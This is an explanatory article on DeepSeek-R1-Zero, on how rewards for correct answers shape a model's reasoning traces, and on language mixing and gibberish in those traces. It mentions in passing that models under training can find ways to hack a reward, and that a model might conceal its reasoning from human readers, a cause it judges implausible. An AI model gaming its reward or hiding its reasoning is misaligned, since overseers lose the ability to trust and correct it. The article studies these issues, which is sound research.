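# Unusual reasoning learned from verifiable rewards, and what is lost when later training removes it

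## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the two kinds of training behind the question

Many current large language models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they give an answer. Developers train much of that reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can take any form, and it is sometimes strange. Models have switched languages in the middle of a thought, lapsed into shorthand, given ordinary words meanings of their own, and written passages that readers could not understand.

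DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known case. DeepSeek gave its successor, DeepSeek-R1, further training to make its reasoning easier for people to read. In one sentence of a long technical supplement, DeepSeek itself raised the possibility that something useful may have been lost between the two models.

### From predicting text to pleasing a reader

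Each of these models begins as a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of documents. R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that this base model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. Much of the detail about the training is in the paper's Supplementary Information.

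A base model continues text, so it answers a question only if an answer is the likely continuation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding instructions, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer. It answered more often when they placed each question in a short script of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

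A model's trace, also called its chain of thought, is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. For "what is 1 plus 2", the model might write a single line noting that the task is to add two numbers and that the sum is 3. A trace for a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens. The model can also use the trace as scratch paper, because each new token it chooses depends on all the text before it. In later steps it can use a half-finished calculation from the trace or, in principle, a note that no human reader would understand.

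Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to shape a trace. Developers collect example responses and adjust the model to make the words in them more probable. In one demonstration that DeepSeek used in preparing data for R1, the question is how much 5 + 4 is. The trace describes starting with 5 and adding 4, and a neatly laid-out solution follows. After enough such examples, a model reasons in the style of whoever wrote them.

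Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores rather than examples. A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check assigns. For example, if a question asks for the equation of a line and the reference answer is y = 2x + 1, a response that ends in that equation earns 1 and any other response earns 0. Only the final answer affects the score, so a page of textbook algebra and a page of notes half in Chinese both earn 1 if they end in the correct equation. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly documented language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach.

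Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no reference answer, and there developers use a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of several responses people would prefer. The paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the classic version. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned from the resulting pairs. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the training minimises

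−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The larger the gap in favour of the preferred response, the smaller the loss.

Two responses to a question about how long to boil an egg might give the same correct time, one in a sentence and the other at the end of six rambling paragraphs. A check on the time alone would score them equally. Most labellers would pick the short one, and a reward model trained on such choices might give it 1.8 and the long one 0.4. Preference tuning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. The preferences can also come from a model instead of a person. For R1's helpfulness data, Guo and colleagues had another DeepSeek model compare pairs of answers and told it to consider whether each was helpful, relevant and concise.

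Fine-tuning on chosen examples and preference tuning both push a model towards text that people write or like, while a verifiable reward pushes it towards right answers, regardless of how it reaches them. How much the first two methods affect the reasoning trace depends on the examples the developer chooses and on whether the reward model scores the trace or only the final answer.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

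Developers commonly run supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on human-written reasoning. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the motive as a hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". Exploration here means trying different ways of solving a problem. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce approaches that the model tries, and a model that has just been trained to copy human solutions will mostly produce solutions like them.

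Guo and colleagues also make a more specific complaint, that human examples often leave out reflection and verification. A textbook's printed solution, for instance, gives the path that worked and omits the checking and the abandoned attempts. In the preprint, they add that imitation limits a model to the level of its examples and prevents it from finding reasoning that is better than human reasoning and unlike it. In the supplement, they go further and say the study demonstrates the harm from fine-tuning. R1-Zero can't demonstrate that by itself, since one run without human examples doesn't show how the same run would have gone with them. The argument is still a clear enough reason for doing the experiment.

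DeepSeek put each question into a short script in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with markers around each part. It gave no other instructions, because the team wanted to see what the model would do without hints about content. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the right markers. It did not measure language, tone or clarity.

Guo and colleagues list four sets of reasoning tasks, all in Chinese or English:

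| Task set | Questions | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final number, expression or equation matches the reference |
| Code | 17,000 competition problems, plus 8,000 bug fixes | The program passes its tests |
| Science | 22,000, mostly chemistry and biology | The chosen option, out of four to eight, is the correct one |
| Logic | 15,000, including ciphers and deduction puzzles | The chosen option or number is correct |

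DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine automatically. It also didn't use neural reward models for these tasks. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint explains that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model under training finds ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted. The decision also matters for the style of the traces, because it meant that no model that favored some prose styles over others scored R1-Zero's outputs during training.

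The algorithm that turned scores into learning was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each response's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A_i is called the advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already produces right answers sometimes, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at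 Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which can keep the model's writing close to where it began. R1-Zero's penalty was light, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. With these settings, the penalty limits how fast the writing can drift but does very little to limit the total drift over training.

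Training ran for 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Each step used 512 responses to 32 questions. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

### What emerged

R1-Zero became very good at the kind of problem it trained on. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The model's accuracy reached 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and the most common answer was scored.

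R1-Zero improved most on the hardest problems. Guo and colleagues tracked its accuracy over the course of training on MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 0.90 to 0.95 early and stayed there. It rose from about 0.78 to 0.95 on level 4, and from about 0.55 to 0.90 on level 5.

The model's writing changed along with its scores. Three experts listed words that suggest a writer is reconsidering, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "wrong" and "check", and the count of these words rose to between five and seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent in bursts after step 8,000. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint includes a trace in which the model, partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's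 an aha moment I can flag here," and then starts the problem again from the beginning.

DeepSeek treats this as reasoning behaviour that the model developed on its own. Longer responses probably explain some of it. Liu and colleagues found that correct responses to MATH questions averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. DeepSeek's count of reflective words rose fivefold to sevenfold, which doesn't clearly show a change of habit if the responses grew by as much. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues used their own sample of questions. The bursts of "wait" also begin at about the point where DeepSeek doubled the length limit. But length alone is unlikely to make an almost absent word common, and Liu and colleagues found that reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model.

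It was not new, though, because the same researchers found DeepSeek-V3-Base writing "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising given DeepSeek's account of the training data, which included a good deal of worked reasoning from the web, with some pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written.

Later work on open models supports the same conclusion. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that did not use "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of its training, learned the word from data it saw before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the word's rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. None of the runs involved a model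 above 32 billion parameters, so they are evidence about R1-Zero only by analogy. Together with the samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base, they suggest that reinforcement learning more likely amplified R1-Zero's use of "wait" than created it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether this reconsidering helped. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that did not. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may still have helped during training by giving the model more approaches to try. But reflection is the most celebrated feature of R1-Zero's traces, and its uneven connection with right answers is a reason not to assume that the odder features were useful.

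### The oddities and DeepSeek's concession

DeepSeek itself reported that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and that some of them mixed Chinese and English. Its release announcement for the models also lists "endless repetition" as a problem. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model mixed languages because its base model's training data was mostly in Chinese and English, and because nothing rewarded it for sticking to one.

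They also noticed that R1-Zero tended to write "we" when it solved a problem, or to avoid the first person altogether, whereas R1 more often writes "I". This habit is strange only for a chatbot, since mathematicians often write "we".

R1-Zero's reasoning was legible on some tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, ran the model within days of its release. The foundation's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports "little to no evidence of incoherence" on those puzzles, and concludes that a model can learn legible reasoning without human examples wherever answers are easy to verify. The analysis also suggests that training like R1-Zero's can lead a model to build its own internal language, which may be true, but coherent traces on these puzzles are not evidence for it.

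DeepSeek's supplement describes how human annotators and a language model rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, to serve as examples for R1. Guo and colleagues write that the motive was "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it sounds like a person thinking aloud, and are put off by a mixture of languages. They also acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning "may possess potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors". Human priors are people's expectations about what a sensible step looks like and what order the steps should come in. If those expectations are too narrow, editing traces to satisfy a reader could discard reasoning that worked.

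The claim is a single sentence hedged with "may", and the passage offers no experiment to support it, so it is weak evidence. But DeepSeek was explaining why it had rewritten the traces, so it had little to gain by suggesting that the originals might have been worth keeping. It also warns that R1's vivid, first-person style in the readable version may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and that this style mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering choices.

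The concession raises two questions. The first is whether the mixed languages and hard-to-read passages helped R1-Zero reach right answers. The second is whether removing them by training a model to be readable makes it solve fewer problems than it otherwise would have.

The answer to either question can be yes when the answer to the other is no. Strange text might help the model reach correct answers and still be removable with little loss, if the model can do the same reasoning in plain English at slightly greater length. It might also contribute nothing. An outcome reward reinforces everything in a successful response, including tangents and dead ends, as Kambhampati told Science News. A model can therefore learn by-product text, which training reinforced because it appeared in successful traces, though it did not cause the success. Removing even useless text could make the model much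 worse, because the rewriting, filtering and extra rewards that remove it also change other things about the model.

The two questions also need different experiments. Researchers have to alter the traces to find out whether strange text is useful, for instance by deleting or translating the strange parts and checking whether the answers change. Finding out what is lost when training removes it requires comparing models whose training differed only in the steps that made the traces readable.

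## How a reward for correct answers changes the way a model writes

R1-Zero's reward depended only on its final answer and on a pair of markers around its reasoning, yet training changed the wording of the reasoning itself. The way GRPO works explains how this can happen, and why a habit can spread through a model's writing whether or not it helps.

### A single update

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO about a year before R1-Zero, for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses in a group differ. GRPO turns their rewards into advantages, then uses these to raise or lower the probability of each response's tokens. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change those probabilities.

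All the tokens in a response share the same advantage. If the response is correct, training equally reinforces the decisive line of algebra, the false start before it and a stray Chinese word.

Some methods give different parts of a response different amounts of credit. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, uses a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response, so different tokens can have different advantages. DeepSeek dropped that network partly to save memory. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* adds that these predictions are hard to make for long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. This worked better than scoring only the answer, but it needs a reward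 model to judge the steps, and DeepSeek used none for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's training therefore could not distinguish useful lines from useless ones in the same response.

The penalty for drifting away from the reference copy also applies token by token. For each token, it is

β (ρ − log ρ − 1), where ρ = reference copy's probability / current model's probability

The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. Suppose that at some point in a trace the reference copy would switch to a certain Chinese word with probability 0.05, and the model in training now does so with probability 0.5. Then ρ is 0.1 and the bracket comes to about 1.4. With the β of 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.056. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, it is 0.0014, which is very small compared with an advantage of 1. DeepSeek also kept replacing the reference copy, so later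 drift was soon measured against a copy that already had the new habit. According to the supplement, the replacement was meant to balance room for exploration over thousands of steps with stable training.

### How a habit can gain without helping

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question. Four mix Chinese and English, and three of those are correct. The other four keep to one language, and only one is correct. Half the rewards are 1 and half are 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct response has an advantage of +1, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

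| Responses | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that mix languages | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Four in one language | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes language mixing more likely whether or not mixing helped the model solve the problem. The model may have happened to mix languages in the responses where it worked longest, and the extra work may have produced the right answers.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. GRPO's net push on any feature of a response is proportional to

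(share of correct responses with the feature) − (share of wrong responses with the feature)

In the example this is 3/4 − 1/4, or one half. The rule limits how useless text can spread. A tic that is equally common in right and wrong responses becomes more common after some groups and less common after others, and these changes roughly cancel, while one that is more common in wrong responses declines. Useless text can keep spreading only if it keeps appearing alongside something useful, for example if the model tends to repeat a word just after good reasoning.

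If every response in a group contains the tic, both shares are 1 and the difference is zero, so comparing outcomes can't remove a habit that appears in every response.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's correct responses and trains the model to imitate them in full. They first trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters under known rules, so they could check whether each step was valid. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. After rejection fine-tuning, the model still made many invalid rewrites, because imitation copies everything in a successful response. GRPO kept invalid rewrites rare, because they were also common in failed responses, which GRPO trains against.

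This suggests that GRPO filters out by-product text better than imitation does, though the test favoured GRPO. An invalid rewrite can easily spoil the answer, so invalid rewrites are common in failures. Harmless filler in a mathematics trace may be no more common in failures than in successes, in which case GRPO would do little to remove it.

### Possible causes, and what each predicts

The worked example shows that odd text can spread, but not why the text is associated with success. The blog post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects the main candidate explanations.

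The model may have found a more efficient language. It might give a common word a special sense, or alternate between two languages, because doing so packs more reasoning into fewer tokens. The unusual text may instead be a by-product, reinforced only because it happened to appear alongside correct answers. 1a3orn compares it to an athlete's lucky socks, which become part of the routine because the athlete wore them on winning days. A third possibility is that filler helps the model abandon a failed approach. Each new token depends on the text before it, so a model that has repeated one approach many times is likely to repeat it again. A stretch of nonsense may make a new approach more likely.

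The text might also drift without any pressure to do so, because nothing keeps it close to ordinary usage. Or the model may have learned two tendencies that work well separately but produce garbled text when a question triggers both. 1a3orn also lists deliberate concealment from human readers as a possible cause, but finds it implausible where developers don't train on the content of reasoning traces.

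These explanations differ in what should happen when someone takes the odd text away.

| Proposed cause | Effect of removing the odd text | Other expected signs |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Accuracy falls a great deal | Word frequencies follow the same statistical law as in human languages |
| By-product text | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all | The rest of the trace depends little on the odd words |
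| Filler that breaks a rut | Accuracy falls somewhat, or the model solves fewer problems over many attempts | The odd text comes in large blocks, and is rarer in models that can use tools |
| Drift without pressure | Penalising the odd text during training costs nothing | None proposed |
| Conflicting tendencies | 1a3orn makes no prediction; probably little, since the text is a symptom | The odd text appears on unusual combinations of topics and does not grow much during training |

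1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation, because penalising mixed or non-human language seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. This doubt is reasonable, although any second reward interferes with the first to some degree, even when the text it removes was useless.

If deleting the odd text from a model's traces lowers accuracy only slightly, the result is hard to interpret. A model trained on traces full of such text has rarely continued traces without it, so accuracy could drop just because the input is unfamiliar. Jozdien, who was preparing a paper on illegible traces at the time, raises this problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post. A large drop would still favour the view that the odd text is a more efficient language, and no drop would count strongly against it.

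The causes can also follow one another. 1a3orn suggests that odd text might begin as a by-product, become more common because it happens to help the model when it is stuck, and end up as part of the language the model reasons in. In that case, the cause someone found would depend on when in training they looked.

### Experiments on training conditions

A team in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme tried to produce strange reasoning on purpose. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes GRPO runs on two small models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning existing models on R1's outputs. The team varied the sampling temperature, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and the response length that the reward favoured.

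Temperature controls how often a model picks its less probable tokens. Several runs on grade-school word problems used a temperature of 1.5 and a small bonus for unpredictable text. Their traces grew steadily stranger while accuracy held steady or rose. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, the traces showed little or no strangeness. One trace from the 1.5 setting is about a girl saving for an $800 phone. It contains a correct calculation in plain English (800 − 240 = 560, and 560 / 80 = 7 weeks), surrounded by fragments of computer code, Thai and Korean.

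On a larger and more varied set of problems, the nonsense appeared even without the bonus. The model still produced some of it when the team later sampled at a normal temperature of 1, so it had learned to produce it during training.

Some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several independent runs. Random drift would be unlikely to produce the same few words repeatedly, so something in the starting model or the training setup probably makes them more likely.

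The team concluded that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense, because the legible parts of nearly every trace contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. This fits the by-product and drift explanations better than the idea of an efficient language, but the team's conclusion is a judgement from reading the traces. As a stricter test, the team proposes training one copy of a model on the traces as they are and another on the same traces with the nonsense deleted, then comparing their accuracy. This would avoid the problem of unfamiliar text, because each copy would learn from the kind of trace it has to write.

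In some runs, the experiments on the reference penalty reversed its sign, so the models received more reward for departing from the reference copy. They often solved the problem legibly and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. At a temperature of 0.3, the same pressure often left the traces completely legible. The pressure therefore made the models differ from the reference in the easiest way, and only when sampling was random enough for them to come across it.

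A tight length budget mostly failed to force the models into the compressed shorthand the team had hoped for. In a short run, a 10-token budget cut responses to about 270 tokens, and accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88.8% for a 500-token budget. In a longer run with a 50-token budget, the model mostly stopped doing useful work and adjusted its text to hit 50 tokens exactly. When the team lowered the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was still generally legible.

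The string-rewriting experiment shows that a tight limit can lead to compression under other conditions. Abdulsalam and colleagues capped responses at 256 tokens and included problems that were too long to solve within the cap one basic rewrite at a time. Their model learned to merge several rewrites into one valid step. These merged steps began to spread at around iteration 5,000, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered the basic ones. The SPAR runs lasted a few hundred steps, and their reward favoured hitting a target length, whereas the cap only ruled out going over. The failure to find a shorthand in the SPAR runs is therefore weak evidence about R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps.

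Requiring a model to write more text than it can use may produce nonsense more reliably. In a comment on the SPAR report, a user called williawa describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast events, a task that was too hard for it. The model's traces grew shorter, and williawa added a penalty for straying too far from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens with a wide margin gave normal text, 1,000 gave strange text and 1,600 gave complete nonsense. The logs are lost, so this is only an anecdote, but a model could plausibly write filler because it is rewarded for length and has nothing useful to add.

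In a larger project, Meta trained a model for research on programming. *CWM* (2025) reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later if some responses that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially in software engineering tasks, where the model works through up to 128 rounds of commands and up to 131,000 tokens before it receives a single reward. *CWM* gives no reason for the pattern, but one reward for so much text can also reinforce a lot of by-product text.

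Meta stopped the increase by rejecting any response containing a token that was rare in general and had a probability below about one in a million at that point. The filter catches bursts of random text, but it would miss common words used with a private meaning and gibberish so habitual that the model gave it a high probability.

Meta also changed two parts of GRPO that affect the style of a trace. It removed the reference penalty because it found the penalty wasn't needed to keep the model's outputs varied. It also removed a step that divides each response's contribution by its length. With that division, each token in a long wrong response is penalised less than each token in a short one, so training favours longer wrong responses on hard questions.

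Temperature also affected DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at a temperature of 1, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that temperatures above 0.7 led to incoherent text in the second round of R1's reinforcement learning.

### New strategies or amplified ones

R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning made the word common. If the base model also already had R1-Zero's strategies for solving problems, training that produces readable reasoning could bring out the same strategies. If reinforcement learning created new strategies, later training could destroy more.

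Shao and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning made their model's most common answer correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems the model could solve at least once in several attempts. They concluded that the training mainly made correct responses more likely, with little change to the model's underlying abilities.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new kinds of problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has learned to solve new kinds of problem should stay ahead of its base model even when k is large. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, they found that the trained models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them when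 k was large.

The pattern grew stronger as training went on. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it did not train on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version of it from a different training run solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

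With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's responses with correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of grade-school questions. For 24 of these problems, at least one response contained correct reasoning.

Their explanation is that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in a game such as Go. Almost any response very different from what the base model usually writes is invalid and earns no reward, so training keeps returning to what the base model already does. Meta's finding that gibberish declines early in training fits this account. Yue and colleagues also found that penalizing the model for moving away from the reference copy, with R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, left accuracy on one attempt about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems solved in 128 attempts.

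The main reply came from Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA, who report in *ProRL* that training for longer finds strategies the base model does not produce even under extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, and their run of 450 steps was short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400.

Long runs need maintenance, however. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA follow-up, describes one run whose programming scores suddenly collapsed, and others that stopped improving while the model moved sharply away from its reference copy. The team got training going again by resetting the reference copy, much as DeepSeek did on a schedule. But NVIDIA says the gains from extra steps eventually level off, and its later method, BroRL, samples more responses to each question instead of training for more steps.

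Two papers from 2026 narrow the disagreement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that training has nothing to reinforce when none of the model's responses to a problem are correct, and argues that some outside structure is needed to get past this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that a model can get past it by improving at simple steps, which it then combines into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

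Both sides can be right, because a base model may be capable of every step in a solution yet almost never complete them all. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model will succeed about 35% of the time.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found something like this in practice. Their base model solved 17.5% of 80 difficult string problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of those in the two hardest groups. After GRPO, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, using the merged steps. They found a similar result in a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logical circuits. The merged steps were valid, so a new strategy need not involve nonsense, though a reader who expects to see every step might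 still find them hard to follow.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for amplification. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter base model answered 120 competition problems, but used its trained counterpart's choice of next token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. These tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gained from training. Accuracy was 10.0% for the base model alone, 18.4% with the trained model's tokens and 19.3% for the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with these tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

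A small share of the tokens therefore accounts for most of the gain, at least in this model. The borrowed tokens also affect everything that comes after them, and responses containing them were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. If R1-Zero's gains are similarly concentrated, developers could rewrite most of a trace with little loss, as long as they kept the few decisive choices.

Those choices may be hard to recognise by reading. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", which adds nothing to the mathematics and which an editor tidying the trace would probably have cut. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and generate the rest itself, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the whole gain from training.

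## Switching between languages: what models do and whether it helps

Language mixing is the easiest of R1-Zero's oddities to study. A program can tell Chinese characters from Latin letters, so researchers can count the switches in a trace. They can also prevent a switch by removing one language's tokens from the model's choices. The most detailed study of Chinese and English is *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, by Li, Xin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2025). They looked at which training stages produce mixing, what the switches look like, and whether a model reasons worse without them.

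### How often models switch

Li and colleagues' program recorded a switch wherever Chinese characters followed Latin letters, or the reverse. Before counting, they deleted formulas, digits, operators and Greek letters, so that Latin letters in a Chinese solution's formulas would not count as a switch into English. They also ignored function names such as "sin", single letters, and short runs of capitals, which usually name a triangle or a line. The program also measured the share of each response that was not in the language of the question.

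They ran ten models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in English and in Chinese translation. These are the results for eight of them:

| Model | Main training after the base model | Chinese problems with mixing | Share of text not in Chinese | English problems with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and preference tuning | 8.8% | 0.23% | 0.0% |
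| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 32.2% | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and preference tuning | 8.4% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 10.9% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes verifiable rewards | 27.1% | 0.38% | 0.0% |

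Nearly all the mixing is English in answers to Chinese questions. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, switched languages about seven times per Chinese problem, but English made up only about 4% of its text.

Li and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards triggers language mixing, and results for two Qwen models seem to support this. The mixing rate is 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview. QwQ-32B-Preview switched about nine times as often per token, so the difference is not mainly due to response length. Its responses were also more than twice as long, which left more room for switches, even though Li and colleagues had prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason at length.

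The DeepSeek models do not fit the conclusion well. R1-Zero is the only model in the table trained from its base model with verifiable rewards alone, and it mixed languages on fewer problems than its base model did. Li and colleagues discount the base model's figure because that model tends to ramble and fails to stop. But R1-Zero also mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek reported.

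Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be their use of greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. If R1-Zero would switch to English at a given point with probability 0.3, ordinary sampling produces the switch in about three responses out of ten, and greedy decoding never does. This could well hide much of R1-Zero's mixing. But both models were decoded this way, so it explains the difference between them only if R1's switches are more often its most probable choice.

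Which model switches more also depends on the measure. R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, but a larger share of its text was in another language (0.82% against 0.38%). It seems to have switched rarely but stayed in the other language for longer, which a reader might well find more disruptive than an occasional English word.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between models can't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, because most of these models also went through supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone can pass on language mixing. The two distilled models they tested, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, mixed languages on 21% to 24% of Chinese problems.

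### One small model during training

Li and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by following one model through reinforcement learning. They used checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, which other researchers had made by applying GRPO to a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues compared the scores of mixed-language and single-language responses to English problems from MATH500.

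| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Language mixing became more common until every response contained it. Li and colleagues write that mixed responses "consistently outperform" the others, but single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200. Every percentage in the second column is a multiple of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have had only 64 responses. If so, the single-language average at step 1,200 is based on nine responses.

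These figures are good evidence that outcome rewards can make language mixing more common, at least in a small model. They are much weaker evidence that mixing helps, because GRPO also reinforces features that accompany right answers without causing them, and it can't reduce a feature once every response contains it.

### Four kinds of switch

Li and colleagues read QwQ-32B-Preview's traces and found four patterns of language switching. The most common is a short phrase in the other language. In one Chinese trace about converting coordinates, the model writes that the division becomes "undefined" when x = 0, with only that word in English. Li and colleagues argue that the English word is more precise here. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" in everyday use, and another can suggest that nobody has defined it yet.

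In a second pattern, the model uses English for technical terms, such as writing "polynomial long division" or "Pythagorean identity" in a Chinese sentence. It has probably seen these terms far more often in English. Bilingual mathematicians do the same, and a reader who knows both languages would have little trouble following.

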